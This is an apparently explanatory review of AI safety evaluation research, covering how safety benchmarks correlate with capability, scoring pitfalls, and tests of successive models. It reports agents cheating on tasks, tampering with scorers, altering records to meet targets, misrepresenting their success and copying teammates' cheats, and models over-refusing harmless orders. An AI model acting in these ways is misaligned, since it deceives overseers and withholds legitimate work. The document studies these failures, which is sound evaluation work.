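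Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after reversing any scale on which a higher number meant less safe. They usually got similar results when they replaced the capability score with the amount of computation used to train each model, so their findings do not depend much on which 12 capability benchmarks they picked.

As an example of a high correlation, the paper cites the 0.815 correlation between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. It treats anything below 0.4 as low. That threshold is sensible for 26 models, because scores on two unrelated tests would correlate between about −0.39 and 0.39 in 95 per cent of samples of that size.

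### Which safety benchmarks track capability

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The table shows examples from both ends of the range. A positive figure means that more capable models tended to score as safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
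| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of social groups in decisions | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.285 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attack text | −0.284 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.499 |
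| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 |

Researchers have used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as tests of alignment, meaning how well a system does what people want. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the two had correlations with capability of 78.7 and 62.1 per cent (they write correlations as percentages), about as high as those between two capability benchmarks. This is unsurprising because people prefer answers that are correct and well written. Researchers have also used QuALITY, an unusual entry in a list of safety tests, to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do.

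By contrast, the more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. MACHIAVELLI's correlation with capability is clearly negative but harder to interpret, because the models' ranking depends on small differences in score.

Ren and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might present a capability gain as a safety gain: work by a safety team is labelled as safety by default, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. The correlations show that such safetywashing would be easy, but not how often it happens. Ren and colleagues give one example, from the benchmark BBQ, which asks questions about members of different social groups. For its ambiguous questions, the passage does not contain the answer, and the model should say so. The other questions are answerable if the model reads the passage carefully. The correlation with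 capability was −0.373 for the ambiguous questions and 0.768 for the answerable ones. BBQ includes the answerable questions for comparison, but Google DeepMind has reported results on them as a measure of safety.

It is hard to predict from a test's purpose how its scores will correlate with capability. Resisting manipulated input could require general competence or be a separate skill, and the data support different answers for different tests. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading paraphrases to ordinary language questions, had a correlation with capability of 0.655. The same questions without the changes had a correlation of 0.617, so the manipulation made almost no difference to what the test measured. Tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43.

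Even two measures of the same property can differ. The Brier score, which the Princeton team also used, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy among chat models answering MMLU questions. A direct measure of calibration error had one of only 0.201. As the previous section noted, the Brier score favours accurate models. In its usual form, where lower is better, it is a sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a),

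where c is a stated confidence and a is the model's actual accuracy at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. The second shrinks as a model gets more answers right.

### Safety tests that share a name

A test of bias should agree with other tests of bias more than with tests of reasoning. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and calculated the rank correlation for every pair. (They left out eight benchmarks, four on which most models scored about the same and four with formatting problems.)

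Capability benchmarks correlated with each other regardless of what they tested. Reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with knowledge tests as with each other, which supports reducing capability to a single score. But among safety tests of refusal, bias and the ability to recognise harmful content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with each other, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

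BBQ accuracy again correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 when the signs of the correlations are ignored (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Poor reasoning is a plausible explanation for the result, though it doesn't fit well with the negative correlation that Ren and colleagues found for ambiguous questions like this one. The two studies used different models and may have scored the questions differently. The result matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

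Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than what it tests. Benchmarks that use an AI model to grade free-form answers tended to agree with each other regardless of subject. A multiple-choice test of refusal had more in common with other multiple-choice tests than with free-form tests of refusal. Similarly, a benchmark's scores for gender bias were closer to its own scores for racial bias than to another benchmark's scores for gender bias.

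Desai and colleagues say that low agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. "Bias" may cover several behaviours that have little to do with each other, and each test may measure one of them well. In that case, a developer that reports a single bias score tells its customers about only one of those behaviours. The pattern of low agreement was the same for models from before and after October 2024, so it probably does not come from one generation.

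### The F1 score and the danger of small samples

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether a company choosing a model for an agent could rely on any one agent-safety benchmark. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four such benchmarks. R-Judge has a model judge whether records of agents' actions are safe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant instructions in the data an agent reads and test whether it follows them. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out.

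The headline score on R-Judge is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall, R, is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. The formula is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Now suppose a model labels every record unsafe without reading any of them. It catches all the unsafe ones, so R = 1. Its precision is the proportion of unsafe records in the benchmark, π, and therefore

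F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the 571 records are unsafe, so a model that labelled every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 1.054/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The problem gets worse as the proportion of unsafe records rises, and at 90 per cent the same strategy would score 0.95.

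F1 does not directly reward a model for recognising safe records. On R-Judge, a model that catches half of the unsafe records and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the safe ones would score about 0.65, less than a model that labels every record unsafe without reading it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, ranks the two correctly, at 0.725 and 0.5.

The choice of score also affects whether R-Judge appears to measure capability. Across 20 models, the rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe. All three scores are calculated from the same answers, so a claim that a benchmark "correlates with capability" is incomplete unless the score is specified.

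Small samples also made the correlations unreliable. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Even the 18-model correlation depended on which models were included, and removing a single company's models could move it to anywhere from −0.22 to 0.39. Specificity's correlation with MMLU also fell as models were added, from 0.85 for the first nine to 0.16 for 20.

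The benchmarks still ranked the 18 models very differently, a finding that does not depend on any correlation. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm but had the worst specificity on R-Judge, where it labelled 96 per cent of the safe records unsafe. It also had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well through incompetence.

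One result did suggest that a safety test measured something other than capability. Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks in a separate test, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for MMLU and GPQA scores. The uncertainty is large (0.17 to 0.97), and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence about safety in general. It does show that two tests of the same behaviour can agree for reasons other than general knowledge.

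### Separating what a model can do from what it chooses to do

Any test in which causing harm takes skill shares AgentHarm's difficulty with incompetent models. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this problem by making the harmful action as easy as the safe one. Each agent gets a task and two tools that are both supposed to complete it, one permitted and the other forbidden with an explicit warning about the consequences. The permitted tool keeps returning errors while the agent receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure on it, for example by bringing a deadline closer. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool, so a higher score is worse.

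The scores ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with Chatbot Arena ratings was about 0.10, and Sehwag and colleagues concluded that a model's capability is largely unrelated to its propensity to take harmful shortcuts. When they gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. The correlation applies to tools with harmful-sounding names and might differ for tools with harmless-sounding ones.

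Chatbot Arena is the measure of capability here, although Ren and colleagues counted it among the safety benchmarks. The evidence favours treating it as a capability measure. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.934 across 53 models between Arena ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding. A company that cited its Arena rating as evidence of alignment would be giving much the same information as its capability scores provide.

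### One general factor or three

Dozens of tests have hundreds of correlations between them, which researchers summarise using factor analysis. They look for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain why scores on some tests rise and fall together. Two studies in 2026 applied factor analysis to tests of safety and alignment and came to different conclusions.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used eight existing benchmarks. They first estimated how strongly each model tends to give the answers that a benchmark rewards, with a formula from educational testing:

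chance of a rewarded answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ describes the model, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from those below it. Unlike a simple percentage, θ gives little weight to questions that don't distinguish between models. They then applied factor analysis to the values of θ for 134 models. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variation, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. They settled on three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they acknowledge that the data do not clearly decide between two and three.

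Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty, protecting privacy and accepting correction. In one scenario, a user claims professional experience to pressure the model into withdrawing a correct criticism of a business plan. Scores on almost all the behaviours rose and fell together, and only self-preservation moved slightly in the opposite direction. The first component explained 60.2 per cent of the variation, against 7.8 per cent for the second. They treat the first component as a general alignment factor and compare it to the g factor in research on human intelligence.

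| | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Petrova and Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Eight existing benchmarks | 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios |
| Models | 134 | 24 |
| Scoring | Each benchmark's own method | One AI judge, marks from 1 to 5 |
| Explained by one factor | 47% | 60% |
| Conclusion | Three factors | One general factor |

One reason for the difference is how the studies treat excessive caution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of these, so scores on the two kinds of test were negatively correlated (between −0.67 and −0.77). A model that refuses everything would score very well on the first kind and very badly on the second. Petrova and Burden's judge gives the top mark only to responses that are both appropriate and helpful, so their marks already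 combine the two qualities.

Scoring methods may be just as important. The three factors found by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues match how the benchmarks score answers. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use AI language models as judges. Both in the contextual-harm group look for set phrases, and both in the truthfulness group use smaller models that classify or compare text. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer test the refusal of harmful requests, like the main refusal benchmarks, but each fell into a different group with a benchmark that scores answers similarly. Given what Desai and colleagues found about scoring, the three factors could partly reflect three scoring methods. Petrova and Burden used the same judge throughout, which would tend to push their results towards a single factor.

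The choice of models also matters. Petrova and Burden's 24 models came from nine companies, and Anthropic's ranked near the top while Mistral's ranked at the bottom. Petrova and Burden note that some companies may invest more in all kinds of safety training, which would make the behaviours improve together even if they have nothing else in common. Their study also had fewer models than behaviours, which makes any factor analysis unstable.

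The study checked whether its general factor was just capability by comparing it with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The correlation was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52 per cent of the variation in the factor (0.72²). But only 19 models had both scores, so the true share could be anywhere from about 16 to 78 per cent. Part of the remaining variation is measurement error, so not all of it reflects safety.

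### What a high correlation does and does not imply

A safety benchmark can correlate with capability either because it tests little else or because capability makes models safer in some respect. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found that models that were better at following instructions generally behaved more safely, probably because they were also better at following safety instructions. It compared only runs that ended in a clearly safe or unsafe way, so capable agents did not look safer merely by completing more tasks. Capability was not enough to ensure safety, however, and some agents acted on assumptions they had not checked.

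Safety and capability can also rise together for unrelated reasons. Newer models are more capable, and many of them have had more safety training. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, so anything else that has improved steadily over time will also correlate with capability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, adjusted every score for release date, which reduced the share of common variation explained by the main capability factor from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent.

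A partial correlation can remove the effect of time. If s is safety, c is capability and t is release date, the formula is

r(sc, given t) = (r_sc − r_st × r_ct) / √((1 − r_st²)(1 − r_ct²)).

Suppose that safety has a correlation of 0.75 with capability and 0.80 with release date, and that capability has one of 0.88 with release date. The partial correlation is then about 0.16. What looked like a test of capability would mostly be a record of when each model came out. (The adjustment can also go too far. If newer models are safer because they are more capable, removing the effect of time removes part of what the researcher wants to measure.)

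Researchers have also compared models from the same company, which are more likely to have had similar safety training. Wang and colleagues did this for six companies, using an enlarged set of about 40 models. The correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's everyday lives, reports a similar result for newer models. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, the capability score rose by 0.71 points, while the score for avoiding harm fell by 0.09. Such comparisons use few models with a narrow range of capability, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but they give little support to the idea that safety automatically improves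 with capability.

Experiments that directly change a model's safety training are more informative about causes than correlations across models. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a 2026 synthesis of research on agent failures, concludes that safety fine-tuning made agents much less vulnerable than growth in general capability alone would predict. So at least some safety scores respond to safety work, but a correlation cannot show how much of a particular gain came from that work.

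A safety improvement is worth having even when it comes from greater capability. Someone who asks a model about a medicine benefits from a true answer whether the developer was working on truthfulness or on general knowledge. Ren and colleagues do not dispute this, but they advise that if larger models will give more truthful answers anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that growth does not solve, such as sycophancy. That advice is reasonable as long as the trend continues and the test covers the failures that matter. Ren and colleagues also warn against concluding that more capable models are safer overall, because the same growth that improves truthfulness increases knowledge useful for weapons.

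### Why a low correlation is not a mark of quality

Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability, but say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Randomly assigned safety scores, for example, would have a correlation of about zero with any other measure.

Real tests contain some randomness too, and it weakens correlations in a predictable way. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, which in this context means the share of the variation in scores that is not due to chance. If the true correlation between a safety property and capability were 0.8 and the reliability of the test were 0.25, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.4. They might then conclude that the test measured something separate from capability, when it was only a poor test. (Errors in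 the capability score would lower the figure further.)

Tests that are too easy have the same effect. In Wang and colleagues' first jailbreak test, half of the 22 models refused every request and so got the same score. The test's adjusted correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. It rose to 0.72 when they averaged the results of three kinds of jailbreak, which left no model with a perfect score.

A strongly negative correlation with capability also needs careful interpretation. WMDP measures dangerous knowledge, and a model that contains more knowledge of biology will naturally contain more that could be misused. The result shows that the hazard grows with capability, but not whether the model would share this knowledge. Finding that out requires testing how the model responds to actual requests.

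### What a usable comparison would require

To test whether safety is keeping pace with capability, a study would need a safety score that a model cannot raise by always giving the same answer. It would need to report refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and to prefer balanced accuracy to F1 where safe cases matter. It would also need at least two tests of each behaviour, scored by different methods. If a multiple-choice test and a free-form test of privacy protection rank models in the same order, the agreement is unlikely to come from the format. Tests of harmful actions should not count a failed attempt as a refusal.

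Testing whether safety scores only reflect capability would require many more models than most of the studies described here used. Researchers need nearly 100 independent models to be 95 per cent sure that two unrelated scores would show a correlation between -0.2 and 0.2. Ten versions of Qwen do not count as ten independent models. To separate capability from safety training, researchers could compare the same model before and after such training, or compare equally capable models from different companies. Developers are best placed to make the first comparison, since outsiders can rarely get a frontier model at both stages.

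The results should include rates of unsafe behaviour as well as correlations. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a forum post by adamk, Ren and colleagues, a reader called nostalgebraist pointed out that safetywashing depends on how much a score rises with capability. A company gains little from advertising a benchmark on which all models score about the same, even if the scores correlate closely with capability.

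Researchers would also have to repeat the analysis as models change. ANLI is a set of language questions that people wrote to fool the best models of the time. When it was new, it may have measured something distinct from general capability. By 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.815, the same as the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT.

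## Tests of successive models on the same scenarios

A company cannot tell from a correlation across dozens of models whether the new version of its AI agent will behave better than the one it already uses. To find out, researchers give both versions the same scenarios and compare the results. Such tests do not show steady improvement. Newer models are generally better at refusing openly harmful orders, and the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheat on test tasks. But when researchers put agents under pressure to reach a target, almost as many new versions behaved worse as behaved better.

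### How a paired comparison works

In a paired comparison, the scenarios, instructions, tools and scoring stay fixed and only the model changes. Leaderboards rarely control all of these. They may combine results from different versions of a test, or from companies that each chose their own prompts and software, in which case part of the gap between two models comes from differences in how they were tested.

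Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Some scenarios tempt nearly every model to misbehave and others tempt hardly any. If the old and new models faced different scenarios, the new one might look worse only because it happened to get the harder ones. When both face the same scenarios, much of that luck cancels out. The uncertainty in the average difference between the two models is

variance = (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂) / n,

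where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of each model's results across scenarios, r is the correlation between those results and n is the number of scenarios. If the standard deviations are equal and r is 0.5, the variance is half of what it would be with two unrelated sets of scenarios (r = 0). Pairing is then worth as much as doubling the number of scenarios.

A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways, including its training data, its safety training and often its size. Testing both on the same scenarios can show that the new version behaves worse, but not which change is responsible.

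### Misconduct under pressure to reach a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety rules when nobody has asked them to. The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each with a performance target. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or alter the records. Some scenarios include deliberately flawed automatic checks, so that an agent could cheat without being caught.

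Each scenario comes in two wordings, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only presents the target as important or desirable. This gives up to 80 runs per model. Four frontier models judge the record of each run on a scale from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as misconduct. A model's judgement of its own runs is not counted. In 96.5 per cent of runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether there was misconduct, but no human checked their scores.

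The current version of the study compares nine models with earlier models from the same product families. The table gives the share of runs with misconduct.

| Family | Versions | Older | Newer | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
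| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| Minimax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. The average across all nine barely changed, going from 31.5 to 32.8 per cent.

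To calculate the intervals, Li and colleagues drew 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed, and worked out the change in misconduct between the two models on that draw. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the results. Only Grok and GPT have intervals that exclude zero, and both got worse. Nine independent comparisons would have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one such result by luck (1 − 0.95⁹), but Grok's interval is too far from zero for luck to be a likely explanation. The evidence for GPT is somewhat weaker, and GPT-5.5 still had the third-lowest misconduct rate of the 12 current models in the study.

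Some progress also doesn't show up in the rates. In the GLM, Minimax and Gemini families, the average severity score fell by more than chance would easily explain. GLM's fell from 1.96 to 0.92, so the newer model's actions in the same scenarios were less serious on average.

Ignorance does not seem to explain most of the misconduct. When Li and colleagues had each model judge records of its own runs, Grok 4.20 rated 46 of its 49 cases of misconduct as unethical, and GPT-5.5 rated 14 of 17. A model could therefore get better at telling right from wrong without behaving better under pressure.

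### Score changes in older open models

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed more generations, but of smaller and older models. They tested three successive versions each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks, most of them modified, covering truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals. With two version changes per family, there were 40 changes in score, of which 19 (47.5 per cent) were for the worse.

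Scores can differ by chance even between equally good models, so Fan and colleagues built a "no-drift" reference to estimate how much scores would vary if the versions in a family did not really differ. For each benchmark and prompt, they pooled the answers of a family's three versions and calculated the share that were correct. They then simulated 5,000 sets of results in which every version had that same chance of answering correctly. Ignoring direction, the average change was 2.22 points in the simulations and 8.00 points between the real models, 3.6 times as large.

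One can check the size of the reference by hand. Each score averages 200 questions over three prompts, or 600 answers. If two versions both have a true success rate p, the expected gap between their scores is about

√(2/π) × √(2p(1 − p)/600),

or 2.3 points when p is 60 per cent. Both this formula and the simulation assume that the 600 answers are independent. In fact the same 200 questions come up with every prompt and every version, so Fan and colleagues treat the reference as a rough yardstick and not as a significance test.

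The figure of 47.5 per cent also makes the trend look flatter than it was. In the published scores, gains averaged 9.8 points and losses 6.0, so the average step raised scores by 2.3 points. The step from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, where scores fell on all five benchmarks, accounted for just over half of all the points lost. Fan and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that a developer or customer should not carry a trust score over from one version to the next without retesting, and their data support it.

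### Harmful orders to a hospital robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. In the study, 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated medical ethics. The violation rate averaged 54.4 per cent and ranged from 6.3 to 98.1 per cent.

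Later models had fewer violations, with a rank correlation of −0.612 between release date and violation rate across all 72 models. The correlation was weaker but still clear among proprietary models (−0.403) and open models (−0.463). Among open models, the effect of release date remained after adjustment for size. The improvement was consistent in the Claude and GPT families but uneven in Gemini and Qwen. Nakao and Takemoto turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, so the results may not match how people normally use these models.

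To check for excessive caution, Nakao and Takemoto had each harmful order rewritten as a similar but harmless one. Across all 72 models, violation rates had almost no correlation with refusals of harmless orders (−0.099). But within the Claude and Gemini families (seven models each), models with fewer violations refused more harmless orders, with correlations of −0.893 and −0.821.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest Claude models in the study, refused 33.5 per cent of the harmless orders, so part of Claude's improvement may be simple caution. In the Gemini family, the older 2.5 models were the most cautious, which may be why that family shows no steady improvement.

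### Why the results differ

A correlation of −0.612 leaves room for many exceptions. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the share of pairs in which the newer model has the lower violation rate is

1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π,

where ρ is the correlation without its minus sign. This gives 72 per cent for all models and 64 per cent for proprietary ones, so the newer of two proprietary models would be the worse one in more than a third of pairs. Some of those pairs are models released years apart. Between successive versions released a few months apart, exceptions are probably more common still, and perhaps not much rarer than on ODCV-Bench, where four of nine successors had higher rates.

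The studies also test different behaviour. Developers have long trained models to refuse harmful requests, and the health attendant study measures something close to that. In ODCV-Bench, the agent has a legitimate task with no instruction to cause harm, and it must recognise that the easiest way to reach the target is wrong. Training in refusal may not help much with this.

Greater capability can even make this kind of misconduct easier. Li and colleagues compared two sizes of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, in 80 pairs of runs. In ten pairs only the larger model misbehaved, and in four only the smaller one did. Some of the larger model's misconduct came from examining its tools more closely and finding loopholes that the smaller model missed. The Qwen3.6 family showed the opposite pattern, with only the smaller model misbehaving in 13 pairs and only the larger one in a single pair.

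### Cheating by the latest frontier models

None of these three studies includes a model from late 2026. The newest figures concern cheating, often called reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task as intended. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a known hazard of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, because a badly designed task can reward the wrong solution. For a time, newer models seemed to cheat more. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, cites tests by Palisade Research in which a version of OpenAI's o1-preview cheated in 36 per cent of runs and the later o3 in 88 per cent.

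In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. For the cheating test, it ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent is counted as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

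| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the tracker also allows some comparisons between generations. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. The improvement is probably real, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, though the score for Opus 5 is uncertain too. Google's Gemini 4 models all did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that comparison may not be fair, because Flash is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models.

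The differences between companies are larger than most of the differences between model generations. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Some developers had already been trying to reduce misbehaviour by their models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. She also warns that it is hard to tell whether a company's training just taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. One would expect lower cheating rates whether or not this happened.

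### False statements

A series of tests over several years would be particularly useful for false statements, since users often cannot spot them. The audit by Fan and colleagues includes a short series using a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, the benchmark on common misconceptions. Scores fell by an average of 3.10 points per version (interval 1.73 to 4.50). This is surprising because Ren and colleagues had found that more capable models did better on TruthfulQA.

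But the average depends on one step, from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, where the score fell 26.6 points to 24.7 per cent. The other seven steps show an average rise of 0.3 points. The test may have caused part of the drop. Models could write only 64 tokens, roughly 50 words, and one of the three prompts encouraged them to reason before answering, so some may have run out of space. Gemma's scores fell at both steps, from 44.8 to 35.2 to 29.7 per cent, while Mistral's hardly changed. None of the four series covers much more than a year or includes a frontier model, so they do not establish a trend in either direction.

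Choosing a true statement from a list is also different from reporting honestly on one's own work, and honest reporting matters more for agents. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Evidence from real use is less dramatic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an analysis of 8,600 real coding agent sessions by the research organisation Transluce. In around 2 per cent of the sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by claiming to have converted a set of tests after deleting one that it could not convert. Both results cover only one point in time. If Transluce repeated its analysis every year and recorded which model was used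 in each session, it could produce the missing series of results across models, although the tasks people give to agents would also change.

### Known faults and new conditions

Published scenarios become less informative over time. Li and colleagues have made theirs public, so later models may have been trained on them, even unintentionally. Such a model could improve on those 40 scenarios without improving on others. Improvements are therefore harder to interpret than deteriorations. Training on the scenarios would tend to make newer models look better, so it is unlikely to explain the rise in misconduct by Grok and GPT. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to avoid this problem, but outsiders are then less able to check them for mistakes.

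Using few scenarios also makes the confidence intervals wide. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no misconduct in the 40 ODCV-Bench scenarios, but its true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 8.8 per cent. A model with that rate would complete 40 scenarios without a failure 2.5 per cent of the time (0.912⁴⁰). Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many scenarios. The interval for Grok's change extends about 12 points either side of the estimate, and narrowing that to 5 points would take roughly 220 scenarios.

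The choice of scenarios can matter as much as their number. In two ODCV-Bench scenarios, models do almost the same work, checking whether experimental results meet statistical thresholds and writing a report. The models misbehaved in 66.7 per cent of runs when the report was for a journal and in 4.5 per cent when it was for the renewal of a research grant. A benchmark of scenarios like the grant one would have made the same models look nearly faultless.

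For the same reason, a model that no longer shows a known fault in one test may still show it in another. Claude 3.7 did not cheat in Palisade's basic test, but the LessWrong post reports that it did when the prompt told it to perform at all costs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can solve the task honestly. If so, a new model could pass all the old tests and still cheat when users give it harder work.

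*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. The rate was 94 per cent when the teammate's cheat had been accepted and 34 per cent when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A paired test that ran such agents one at a time would have missed most of this cheating.

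## Transparency indices, company report cards and incident records

The experiments in the previous sections needed little more than access to a model. To learn what data went into the model, how its developer checked it for dangers or how often it fails in ordinary use, outsiders depend on what the company publishes and what journalists and users report. Several groups have turned this material into scores, grades and counts. These support the claim that developers disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, although the best-known figure exaggerates the decline. They are much weaker evidence about whether the systems themselves became less trustworthy.

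### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

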